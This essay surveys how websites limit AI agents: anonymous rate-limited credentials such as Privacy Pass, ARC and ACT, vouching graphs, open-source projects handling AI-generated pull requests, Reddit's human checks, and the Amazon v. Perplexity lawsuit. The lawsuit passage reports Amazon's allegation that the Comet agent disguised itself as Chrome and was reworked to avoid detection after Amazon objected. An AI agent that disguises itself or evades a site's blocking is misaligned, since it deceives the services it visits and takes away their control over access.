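The simplest way for an issuer to give everyone the same number of free uses is to hand out untraceable single-use tokens. Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, works this way. Engineers first developed it to spare users of the anonymity network Tor from repeated CAPTCHAs. Marta's phone picks a random serial number *w* and a random number *b* to disguise it, then sends the issuer w × b^e, where *e* is part of the issuer's public key. The issuer raises this to its secret power *d*, which gives w^d × b. The phone divides by *b* to get w^d, which is the issuer's signature on *w*,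 even though the issuer has never seen *w*. (The real version signs a hash of *w*, and all the arithmetic uses remainders.) When Marta spends the token, the site checks the signature and rejects the token if *w* has already been used.

Agents would need many of these tokens. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), which proposes such limits for agents, estimates that issuing 1,000 tokens would take about 500 kilobytes of traffic. A user also can't safely use the same token at two sites, because the sites could compare serial numbers. Nobody can cancel one user's tokens once the issuer has signed them.

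Cryptographers already knew how to get many uses out of one credential. *STAR* (2026), a recent design for anonymous rate limits, cites a 2004 paper by Teranishi, Furukawa and Sako on "k-times anonymous authentication". In 2006 Jan Camenisch and four co-authors published a scheme with a limit that renews itself every period, such as 20 uses a day. It also identifies anyone who cheats. With each use, the phone sends a value

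D = P × F^R,

where *P* is the user's public key, *F* is a secret number specific to that use, and *R* depends on a fresh challenge from the site. One such value reveals nothing about *P*. But if the user tries to pass off the same use twice, the site has D₁ and D₂ with the same *F* and different values of *R*, and it can calculate

P = (D₁^R₂ / D₂^R₁)^(1/(R₂ − R₁)).

Honest users stay anonymous, and anyone who goes over the limit reveals their own key.

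Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), which engineers at Apple and Cloudflare proposed for Privacy Pass, work similarly but with a milder penalty. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes three stages, shown here in simplified form.

1. To get a credential, the phone picks a secret *m* and sends it in disguise as g^m × h^r, where *g* and *h* are public and *r* is random. The server has two secret numbers, x₀ and x₁. It picks a random *U* and, without learning *m*, helps the phone obtain V = U^(x₀ + x₁m). Only the server could have produced a *V* that fits, so the pair (U, V) works like a signature on *m*.
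2. For use number *i* at a particular site, the phone hashes the site's label into a number *t* and sends the tag t^(1/(m + i)). It adds a zero-knowledge proof that *m* belongs to a valid credential and that *i* lies within the agreed limit. The site sees neither *m* nor *i*.
3. The site stores the tags and refuses any it has seen. With a limit of 100, the phone can make 100 different tags for that site. The 101st request has to repeat a value of *i*, so it repeats a tag. The site then knows that two requests came from the same credential, though not whose it is.

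This generalizes the concert venue's "ticket 1" and "ticket 2" labels and hides the number. Because *t* differs from site to site, Marta can use one credential at every site that can verify it, and each site can enforce its own limit.

The phone has to give each of her 40 agents its own numbers. If each agent gets a copy of the credential and starts counting from zero, they will all send the same tag. The site will reject 39 of them, and the matching tags will show that all 40 belong to the same person.

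In Cloudflare's tests, a server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue an ARC credential that can be used 1,000 times, compared with 99 milliseconds to issue 1,000 tokens of the faster of two existing types. But checking each use took 0.74 milliseconds for ARC and 0.06 for the tokens, so the tokens still took less server time overall. ARC's main advantages are that issuing it takes less traffic and that it allows separate limits for different sites.

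ARC's future is now in doubt. The IETF's working group stopped developing it on 22 July 2026 because the group couldn't find an attractive version that would keep uses unlinkable against quantum computers, according to the status page of the IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026). This is hard because a quantum computer that could work backwards from a tag would recover m + i, and one person's tags would give a run of neighbouring numbers. Anyone who had stored the tags could then link that person's visits years later. The decision also affects Rescorla and Barnes, whose April draft on anonymous bots used ARC to limit each agent separately.

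### Credits that a site can take back

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) replace the fixed number of uses with a hidden balance that the holder can spend in parts (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026). The phone proves that it has enough credit without revealing how much, and hands over the old credential's serial number. The server returns a new credential with the updated balance. If the server suspects abuse, it can refund less or return nothing, which leaves the user with no credit. This is quite close to a refundable deposit, except that the user puts down access instead of money.

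| | Single-use tokens | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one issue provides | One use | Up to a fixed number of uses per site | A balance to spend in parts |
| Use by 40 agents at once | Yes, with a token each | Yes, if they share out the numbers | No, one request at a time |
| Early withdrawal | No | No | Yes, by refusing a refund |

The queue in the ACT column is deliberate. Schlesinger lists it as an advantage in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* and notes that Cloudflare and Google are exploring ACT as a way to limit AI agents. If each exchange takes a tenth of a second, 40 agents sharing one credential can make ten requests a second in total, a limit that a person would never notice.

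Cloudflare's plan for agents combines the two systems. Requests from many customers of an AI company come from the same data centres, so a site that blocks one attacker may block everyone else using that company's agents. Cloudflare would have the AI company vouch for each logged-in user, who gets a credential good for one introduction per site. The site exchanges it for an ACT balance and deducts more for suspicious requests than for normal ones. Cloudflare's demonstration gives an agent three credits to look at a pizza menu. The issuer and the site must share a secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare works only at sites that use Cloudflare.

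Mozilla wants a more open arrangement called PACT. Any site that has a relationship with a user, such as a VPN company with a paying subscriber, could issue endorsements. A "moderator", often the destination site itself, accepts an endorsement and issues a credential with a balance. An agent can carry its user's credential, but it gets no more access than the user would. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), a draft of the underlying cryptography, limits each endorsement to one use. Any attempt to use it again is exposed by a repeated code.

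To protect privacy, the moderator learns only that the endorsement came from some issuer on its list. Mozilla acknowledges that every newcomer therefore has to start with the same access, which in practice is whatever suits the weakest issuer. Mozilla counts phone numbers among the naturally scarce things that could support an endorsement, but 50 American phone verifications cost about $13 and, at 100 uses each, would give Marta 5,000 uses.

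### Adding a one-per-person issuer

A fixed-use credential limits how many actions each credential allows, so Marta's total still depends on how many credentials she can get. If the issuer gives each person only one, that total is capped. For example, the office could let every resident file up to 20 complaints a year without charging anyone or learning which complaints came from the same person.

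*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes such a system for the European Union, whose member states must provide residents with a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Marta's wallet shows her state identity credential to an issuer but withholds her name and other details. The issuer gives her a fixed number of blind-signed tokens for the period, and her browser spends one each time it opens a session at a site. Her agents may spend tokens from the same allowance, and the site can't tell whether a token was spent by Marta or by an agent.

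As with the concert tickets, allowances from different issuers add up. If three issuers each give her 20 tokens, she can open 60 sessions on a site that accepts all three. The site must also limit what happens within each session. If her agents fetched 60 pages a minute for half an hour in each one, they would fetch 108,000 pages in total.

Porcelli acknowledges that the ceiling doesn't hold yet. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates for it, so it doesn't have to keep names. Current wallet rules let users delete a pseudonym and create another, so Marta could show her identity credential again and collect 20 more tokens. The issuer could count identity credentials instead, but that would stop working once wallets protect privacy by showing each copy of a credential only once. A pseudonym that users can't replace at will would close the gap. The EU's technical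 framework includes this as a long-term requirement, but today's wallets don't support it.

A forum that relies on fixed-use credentials can't recognise someone it has banned, a drawback they share with the venue's single-use ticket codes. If it receives 20 posts, it can tell only that each came from someone permitted to post. Rescorla and Barnes say that anonymous authentication rules out deny lists and audits of a bot's behaviour, among other things. ACT lets the forum withhold further credit from whoever is presenting the credential at the time, but if a reader reports a libel a week later, the forum has no code to look up.

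## The case for local standing instead of one global identity

Supporters of local standing want more services to let communities judge their own members. A forum that keeps a history for each member can do this even when a reader reports a libel a week late, because it can look up the account, read its earlier posts and ask the members who know its owner. Supporters would also let people hold several partial identities, recognised by different communities, with no single proof that each human has only one account.

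Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, developed much of this case, first with two co-authors and later in his own essays. In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), he accepts that zero-knowledge proofs protect privacy but argues that most of the remaining risks come from limiting each person to one identity, whether the issuer checks passports or irises.

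### What people lose with only one account

An ordinary person can open about five Google accounts today, and many people keep one social media account under their own name and another for close friends. If a social network gives each person a single lasting code, Marta can have only one account there. The code hides her name from the network, but once she posts about her bookshop, readers will know who wrote her posts about her divorce.

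The rule also makes coercion easier. An employer or official who forces Marta to hand over the secret number behind her codes can compute them all and find everything she has posted. Buterin notes that the US government has begun to require visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. Someone with several unconnected accounts can reveal two and hide the rest, since nobody knows how many there are. Buterin opposes even a fixed allowance of five accounts, because an official could then demand all five.

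Errors also matter more when everything depends on one check. A stateless person has no passport, an injury can make an iris unreadable, and a hostile government could print passports for millions of people who don't exist. Buterin (2023) worried in an earlier essay, *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, that a biometric system that wrongly rejects someone could shut that person out of much of online life.

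### Several identities at a rising price

Buterin wants each extra identity to cost more than the last, rather than being free or selling at a flat price. At a flat price, someone with ten times the resources can buy ten times as many votes and also has ten times as much at stake in each one, so their advantage is a hundredfold. He reasons that if *N* identities bring an advantage of N², they should cost N². With a base price of $1, five identities would cost $25, and $5,000 would buy 70 votes instead of the 5,000 it would buy at a flat $1 each.

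But to charge Marta $3 for her second identity, somebody has to know that she already has one. In 2023 Buterin suggested building the price into a one-per-person system, which could count each person's identities. By 2025 he preferred an arrangement in which each additional identity is harder to get and nobody has to keep count. Most people have some of the common forms of identification, few have all of them, and each additional one takes more trouble to get. If services accept many kinds, a person can hold a few identities but not a thousand. Adler and colleagues had accepted the extra accounts that several issuers make possible as a tolerable flaw. Buterin wants those extra accounts, and he worries that one issuer will become so common that services accept nothing else.

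He thinks this cost rises even faster than N². That seems doubtful for any service that accepts phone numbers, because the thousandth verification costs no more than the first. The price per verification rises only if every accepted form of identification is hard to get twice.

Buterin also supports an explicit version, in which people and organisations vouch for one another. *Decentralized Society* (Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin, 2022) calls an account in such a system a "Soul". It collects tokens that the owner can't sell, such as one from a university to a graduate or from a club to a member. Nobody enforces one Soul per human. Marta could open a second, but it would have no tokens, so few people would lend to it or give its vote much weight.

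Their main objection to proof of personhood is that it treats all humans alike, while most decisions about trust depend on who someone is and whom they know. They would give less weight to votes from Souls that share many tokens. A thousand supporters from one club might have about as much influence as the ten independent raters in the earlier book-review example. This discount applies to one operator's fake accounts, which tend to share the same few tokens, and to real people who share a bias. But it wouldn't apply to the thousand reviewers whose agents run on the same AI model unless something recorded which model each used.

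The discount also gives people a reason to hide their memberships. Weyl and colleagues reply that people need membership tokens to gain influence inside each community, but they concede that the two incentives won't reliably cancel out. Keeping identities separate, as in Buterin's later essay, makes the problem harder because it also hides the overlaps that the discount depends on.

### How a web of acquaintances exposes fake accounts

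BrightID verifies people through their acquaintances. As Buterin described it in 2023, newcomers join a video call called a "verification party", where everyone verifies everyone else. People can reach a higher level of verification if enough members at that level vouch for them.

Such a system forms a graph, with a dot for each account and a line for each vouch. An attacker can easily create a million accounts that all vouch for each other, but each line from that cluster to the rest of the graph requires a real member to vouch for a fake one. So even an enormous cluster has only a few lines connecting it to everyone else.

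Software can find such a cluster by taking random walks. Suppose 10,000 real members have links to ten other real members each, and an attacker has obtained 50 links between real members and fake accounts. The software starts at a random real member and follows a random link, then another, for ten steps. The real members have about 100,000 link-ends between them, and 50 of these lead to fakes, so the chance that a walk ever crosses over is at most about

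10 × 50 / 100,000 = 0.5 per cent,

however many accounts the attacker has created. An average real member is the end point of about 0.01 per cent of walks. If the system accepts every account that gets at least half that share, no more than about 100 fakes can pass. Douceur's simple vouching rule had no such limit. Here all the fakes must share the few walks that cross those 50 links.

This limit grows with the number of links, so an attacker with 500 links could get about 1,000 fake accounts accepted. To gain links, the attacker could pay members to vouch, or hire people to attend verification parties and then hand over their accounts. Buterin reported in 2023 that two other identity projects saw few serious deepfake attacks because hiring low-wage workers was cheap and easy. Agents that can chat convincingly for months may now offer another way, because they could befriend many members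 at once. Video calls provide less protection than they used to, and Buterin expected checks that rely on ordinary cameras to last only another year or two.

Real people can also abuse the system. A rich, well-connected person could get friends to verify several accounts, while someone with few friends may struggle to verify one.

### Open-source projects stop trusting strangers

Open-source software projects have tried local standing in response to AI. Most used to accept pull requests from anyone. In *Vouch*, the documentation for a tool he wrote, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto explains that this worked for over 20 years because it took effort to understand a codebase well enough to change it, which kept out many poor contributions. AI tools now let people submit plausible code they don't understand.

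In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers (the people who run a project) had labelled as "slop" or something similar. They found 1,786 in 76 projects, with two projects accounting for 42 per cent of them. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May. The true total is probably much higher, since a maintainer can close a bad pull request without labelling it.

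Most of the 1,074 accounts responsible had opened only one such pull request. If most belonged to different people, a rule of one account per person would have let nearly all of them through, as would any reasonable cap per person. Even if *k* and *r* in the earlier formula both equal 1 for every contributor, the maintainers can still have too much to read.

GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, has added several controls. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced in February that projects could turn off pull requests or accept them only from people with write access (permission to change the code directly). In June, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) announced a cap on how many pull requests each outsider may have open at once. Pull requests from AI agents count towards their user's cap, according to GitHub's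 *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Projects can exempt outsiders they trust. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026) describes the controls as distinguishing between unknown contributors, trusted outsiders and people with write access.

Hashimoto's tool, which Willison covered on 7 February, requires people to be trusted before they can contribute to a project. Each project decides whom to admit and why. "I'm not the value police for the world", Hashimoto wrote. A project keeps a text file with one username per line and a minus sign before anyone it has "denounced". Someone with write access adds a name by commenting "vouch" in a discussion. When a stranger opens a pull request, the software checks the file and can close the request automatically.

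He uses the tool for Ghostty, his terminal program. He sends Ghostty's new bug reports to an agent most mornings and finds the answers useful 10 to 20 per cent of the time, according to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*, so he isn't trying to keep AI out. Ghostty already required contributors to disclose AI use, but that rule depends on their honesty. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, authors disclosed AI use in 14 per cent of cases.

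Robles and German (2026), in *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, studied the AI policies of 209 projects and picked out five that restrict outside code while their own maintainers use AI agents. OpenAI's Codex accepts outside code by invitation only, and the web browser Ladybird no longer accepts public pull requests. Both still welcome bug reports. Robles and German attribute the change to the time that reviews take, because a maintainer who understands a problem can often have an agent fix it faster than they could review a stranger's fix.

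It is still unclear how well vouching works. Hashimoto calls his tool experimental, and its documentation gives no figures on its effect. Raskin and colleagues counted 335 flagged pull requests in July, five months after Vouch appeared, but they didn't compare projects that use it with projects that don't. They cite an analysis of 294 projects in which maintainers accepted a smaller share of pull requests in 2025 than before, with a larger drop for one-time contributors. This suggests that a contributor's history has become a better guide to quality, though maintainers may also have grown more suspicious of strangers.

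### Newcomers, bribes and large numbers

Critics worry about newcomers because the random-walk test can reject real members who have few links. A real member with ten links receives an average share of the walks and passes easily, but one with four receives about 40 per cent of that share and fails, as a fake would. A lower threshold would admit this person along with more fakes. Buterin acknowledges that people who know nobody in the graph can hardly join it, and that whole regions may be left out.

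Robles and German see a similar danger in Ghostty's rule. People tend to befriend others like themselves, so maintainers may admit people who resemble them, and future maintainers will come from that group. Contributors used to learn a project by having their code reviewed. If agents replace outside contributors, a project may look healthy for years while nobody is learning to take over.

Supporters can reply that Ghostty's outsiders may still report bugs, join discussions and ask someone to vouch for them. Robles and German don't want projects to reopen to everyone, which would bring back the burden of reviewing. An open-source licence also lets a rejected contributor copy the software and develop it separately. Marta's city can offer no equivalent, and a resident has a right to object to the bus lane even if no neighbour will vouch for her. Local standing therefore suits communities that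 may choose their members, but it is a poor basis for public services.

Weyl and colleagues raise the problem of bribery themselves. A conference could sell proof of attendance, and enough bribes would make a bot appear to have real social ties. They suggest starting with communities whose members meet repeatedly, such as workplaces and churches, and marking the record of anyone who vouches for a bot. Cryptography can also keep people from proving how they vouched, so a briber can't tell whether the bribe worked. To deter the sale of whole accounts, they would let the owner's communities restore a lost key. A buyer would then risk paying for an account that the seller later recovers.

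They add that proof of personhood is also open to bribery, because most people haven't enrolled and an attacker can pay some of them to do so. That is fair, but each recruit gives the attacker only one identity, while a corrupt member can vouch again and again unless the system limits the damage, as the random walks do.

Supporters of local standing have the most trouble answering the objection that it doesn't scale. The Ethereum Foundation's *Resilient plural identity* describes vouches as taking little effort but being easy to forge in large numbers. Vouch lets a project import other projects' lists, which saves work but also spreads their mistakes. The payment network Circles measures trust from each user's own position in the graph, so it can't give a poll one list of eligible voters. Buterin would use the global check to get local standing started, by building a large social graph from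 people who already have one-per-person credentials. He objects mainly to relying on that check alone.

### What a voucher answers for

Suppose Marta fixes two bugs in the stock-keeping software her shop uses, and a maintainer called Tom vouches for her. A month later, her agents open 30 pull requests under her name. Ghostty's rule would allow all 30 because a contributor needs approval only once, and the tool can't distinguish her agents' work from her own.

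In the systems that Buterin describes, someone who vouches for a new member may face a penalty if that member turns out to be fake. Tom would face no penalty, because Marta is real. But he wrongly predicted, from two fixes that she had understood, that her future work would be worth reading. If an agent wrote those fixes too, they were better evidence about the AI model than about her, and any stranger could have submitted the same code.

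Vouch sets no penalty for people who vouch for others and leaves such rules to each project. If Tom risked his own standing on everything Marta's agents did, he would be foolish to vouch for anyone he didn't know well, and newcomers would find it even harder to get in. If he risked nothing, he could vouch for anyone who asked. A workable compromise might be to hold Tom responsible for what he could have known when he vouched, and Marta for everything she submits afterwards. Tom or another maintainer could also withdraw the vouch as soon as the 30 pull requests arrived.

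Withdrawing a vouch does less good when the person is already an insider. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) describes how a member of the technical steering committee of Node.js, a widely used programming tool, submitted 19,000 lines of code generated with Claude Code. More than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions from the project. A vouch list would have let the submission through, and GitHub's cap on open pull requests doesn't apply to people with write access. To protect its reviewers, a project would also have to limit how much code its most trusted members can submit at once.

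## May a service turn away a verified customer's agent?

A software project can choose whose code it reviews. Online shops and forums usually accept anyone who follows their rules, but some now want people to use the site themselves instead of sending an agent. Suppose Marta has one account at a large online shop and sends one agent to buy one kettle. She is a real customer, is within every limit and will pay, but the shop may still want to refuse her agent.

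Some people think services should be free to turn away a verified customer's agent, at least where their value depends on human attention or where agents would make a queue unfair. Others regard the agent as Marta's own software, like her browser or a blind customer's screen reader (a program that reads web pages aloud). They think refusing it harms users, especially disabled users, and protects established companies from competition.

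### Places that want people in person

A parent who asks a forum which pushchair copes with cobbled streets wants to hear from someone who has pushed one over cobbles. An agent can write a fluent answer from the manufacturers' websites, but the parent could have asked an agent without visiting the forum. Votes, which Digg's managers found they could no longer trust, also help readers only if the voters looked at the posts. Limits on numbers don't meet this objection, because even a single comment from a verified member's agent lacks the first-hand experience the parent wanted.

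Agents make queues unfair by checking more often than people do. Suppose a clinic's website offers cancelled appointments to whoever asks first. Ninety-nine patients each look once an hour, at random times, and one patient has an agent that looks every ten seconds. When a slot appears, the agent has about an 87 per cent chance of getting it, and each of the other patients has about one chance in 800. A limit of one appointment per patient makes no difference, since the agent's owner only wants one. If all 100 patients get agents, their chances are equal again, but the website receives 36,000 requests an hour instead of the 100 it would receive if everyone looked once an hour.

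The clinic could end the race fairly without banning agents, by collecting requests for an hour and then drawing lots. The forum has no such alternative, so the case for admitting only people is stronger there.

### Reddit's labels and checks

The discussion site Reddit adopted a policy in March 2026 that tries to keep conversation human without banning all automation. Accounts that openly run on permitted software carry an [App] label. If an ordinary account shows signs of automation, Reddit can ask for proof that a human is behind it. It accepts passkeys and Face ID, Apple's face recognition. Reddit also said it removes about 100,000 accounts a day.

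That comes to more than 36 million a year, but one spammer may have opened thousands of them and may open more tomorrow. The figure also doesn't show how many bots Reddit missed or how many real people it removed by mistake. It is mostly evidence of how many invented users Reddit has to deal with. Marta's case depends on the proof that Reddit asks for, which works roughly like this:

1. Reddit sends her phone a fresh random number.
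2. The phone asks for her face, fingerprint or PIN and checks it on the device. Reddit never receives a picture.
3. The phone signs the number with a private key that belongs to this one account, and adds a marker to say that it has verified its user.
4. Reddit checks the signature with the matching public key.

If the phone is genuine, someone who could unlock it was there at that moment. (Software can imitate a phone and add the marker itself, so a careful service also needs evidence of what kind of device produced the signature.)

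Like any passkey, this one can't show that a person has only one account. The phone creates an unrelated key for each account, because a shared key would let websites track people across accounts.

The check also doesn't establish who writes the next post. Marta can look at her phone at 9:00 to pass it, and an agent in her logged-in browser can start posting at 9:01.

Reddit could demand a scan before every post, but Marta could still approve posts without reading them, just as she might with her agents' requests for permission. Someone with a hand injury who dictates posts and moves around the site with scripts might face more checks than anyone else, since their activity looks automated. The policy is more useful against a spammer with 10,000 unattended accounts, who now has to find a way to answer challenges on many of them.

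### Software that belongs to the user

A browser already fetches pages, blocks pop-ups, stores passwords and fills in addresses for its user, and web engineers have long called it a "user agent". Nobody asks a shop's permission before using one. For a customer who can't control a mouse or follow a crowded page, telling an agent what to buy may be the only practical way to get through a checkout. A shop that requires customers to click for themselves excludes that customer, just as blocking screen readers excludes people who rely on them.

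Journalists and researchers depend on automation as well. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed jointly with the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that automated tools are often the only way to investigate large platforms. Researchers use them, for example, to look for discrimination on housing and job sites. According to the brief, the software usually does nothing that a person couldn't do by hand, given enough time.

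The comparison with a screen reader is limited, because an agent may choose the kettle itself instead of leaving the choice to its user. The phrase "given enough time" also leaves out the clinic's problem, where the agent's owner wins because the software is so fast. The argument is strongest for one agent that does what one customer could have done, at a pace the service can handle, and it doesn't oblige a service to admit all 40 of Marta's agents.

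### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

American courts have begun to consider the argument in a case about shopping. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose optional assistant can find and buy things. Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

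Amazon said in its complaint that Comet disguised itself as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Retail Insight Network reported that Amazon had detected Comet in August 2025 and alleged that Perplexity responded to its objections by releasing new versions that avoided detection. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) quotes the passage in which Amazon compared this to a break-in and argued that using "code rather than a lockpick" made it no less unlawful.

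Perplexity replied that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports that the company later told the appeals court that Comet does nothing different from a person visiting the shop with a browser.

Much depended on whose computer does what. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined, divides Comet into a browser and an assistant on the user's computer, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. If Marta asked Comet for a kettle, it would work as follows:

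1. The browser on her laptop requests a page from Amazon and displays it. If she has logged in, the browser also sends a cookie, a small piece of data by which Amazon recognises her. Her password stays on the laptop.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers with her request.
3. Perplexity's AI works out what to do next, such as clicking on the second kettle, and sends the instruction back.
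4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which then contacts Amazon again.

Perplexity's servers select what to click but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The brief also says that anyone can view most of Amazon's pages without logging in. This public access helps an agent that compares prices more than one that buys, because buying requires the customer's account.

### Three rulings on who visits the shop

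The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out, but Perplexity's users were entitled to use their own accounts, so the courts had to decide whose permission counted.

On 9 March 2026 a district judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of a violation. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which an appeals court held a company liable because it kept using Facebook, with users' consent, after Facebook told it to stop.

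Two judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order about a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

On 4 August three judges of the same court threw out the injunction. The law applies to whoever accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person or a company. They wrote that Comet's assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user is the one accessing Amazon. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the judges did not consider receiving screenshots and returning instructions to be entering Amazon's servers. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

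The judges also worried about ordinary customers. Under Amazon's theory, people could face criminal liability for using an agent, as McCarthy notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). They wrote in their opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost reported.

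This was the first federal appeals court decision on agents and the hacking law, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The ruling is narrower than either side wanted. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", left other kinds of claim open, and ruled only on Comet's design. If Marta's 40 agents ran in browsers that a company hosts in a data centre, that company's computers would contact Amazon directly. That would look more like the Power Ventures case, and Amazon might have a better chance of winning.

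The court also did not decide that Amazon must serve agents. In a footnote, it preserved Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service, the contract customers accept when they open an account. If Comet is simply Marta's tool, as the user's-own-software argument holds, then Marta is the one who breaks the terms when she uses it. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users.

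### Where the dispute stands

Amazon relied on those terms within two weeks. On Sunday 20 September it blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. People who used Muse to visit Amazon saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" violates the conditions of use that customers have accepted. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency.

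The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes both moves as relying more on contract law than on hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. This could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, because the August ruling assumed that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly. When Amazon filed the new complaint, no injunction kept Comet out and no court had reached a final judgment.

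Amazon wants outside agents to "operate openly" and also to respect a service's decision not to take part. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which are supposed to respect a restaurant's wishes. The comparison suits a company that takes orders from the public and passes them on, much as Perplexity did in 2024 with a tool called "Buy with Pro". According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon says the tool placed orders through accounts that Perplexity managed. The comparison fits Comet less well, because Comet runs on the customer's computer and uses the customer's own account.

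The two demands also work against each other. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, but it had asked Meta to remove Amazon altogether, so identifying itself would not have got Muse in. If services block every agent that identifies itself, companies have a strong reason to build agents that don't, and little reason to sign their agents' requests, even though signatures can show which company's agent is visiting.

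### Protecting customers or protecting the shop

According to Jones Day, Perplexity says Amazon is trying to suppress a competing product that would weaken Amazon's advertising and its efforts to sell customers extra items. Amazon has its own agents to promote. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) mentions "Buy For Me", which shops across brands from within Amazon's app, and an assistant called Rufus. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported that Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping in May 2026 and put it in the main search bar.

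Amazon has also blocked the software that ChatGPT uses to fetch live information for its users, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). The risk of unauthorised purchases doesn't easily explain this, because reading a page doesn't involve buying anything. Scot Wingo, whose company helps brands prepare for AI shoppers, told Modern Retail that Amazon wants to be "the front door" of the internet and that he expects it to fight for a long time.

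Some of Amazon's other objections deserve more weight. It says Muse appears to capture and store customers' log-in details, and a company that holds millions of them would attract thieves. Meta replies that the details are stored securely and that the agent uses them without seeing them. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, but an audit could establish it. According to Constantin, Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised pages and may show people products without regard to their shopping history. Customers can return to those pages at any time, so this seems a better reason for Amazon to dislike agents than for customers to avoid them.

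A shop can have both a good security reason and a commercial motive for the same ban. One practical test is whether it publishes security requirements that an outside agent could meet and admits the agents that meet them. Amazon's request that Meta remove the shop entirely suggests that, for Muse at least, better security would not have been enough.

### Ticket limits in American law

Goldman points out that the August ruling is in tension with an older case about tickets. In 2007 Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, a company whose software let brokers buy scarce seats quickly. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, so by the reasoning in the Perplexity case, the brokers rather than RMG accessed Ticketmaster's site.

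Congress later passed a law specifically for tickets, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016, which covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It forbids anyone to circumvent a technological measure that a seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its posted rules about the order in which people buy. It also forbids anyone to resell tickets that they know, or should know, were obtained that way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states enforce it.

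The act's main prohibition covers getting around restrictions on ticket purchases and, despite the act's short name, doesn't mention bots. It could therefore apply to staff who get around a limit by hand, but it wouldn't apply to an agent that buys tickets without getting around any restriction.

The FTC brought its first cases under the act in January 2021, more than four years after it passed, against three New York ticket brokers. In August 2025 it sued a Maryland broker, Key Investment Group, which it accused of using thousands of Ticketmaster accounts and disguising its internet addresses. The FTC alleged that the broker used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert in Las Vegas, where the limit was six. That averages 5.6 tickets per account, so every account could have obeyed the limit even though the broker's total was about 45 times the limit. The broker denied using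 bots. In September 2025 the FTC and several states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging that they had knowingly let brokers evade the limits.

These cases concern brokers who bought in bulk through many accounts. They don't settle whether Marta may send one agent, through her one account, to buy two tickets when the limit is two. The wording of the act suggests that the answer depends on what the agent has to get past:

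- If the venue allows agents and hers waits in the online queue like everyone else, it exceeds no limit and evades no control. Nothing in the act appears to forbid this.
- If the venue's terms ban agents but no technical measure keeps them out, she breaks her contract with the venue. She probably doesn't break the act, which protects technological measures and not every sentence in the terms.
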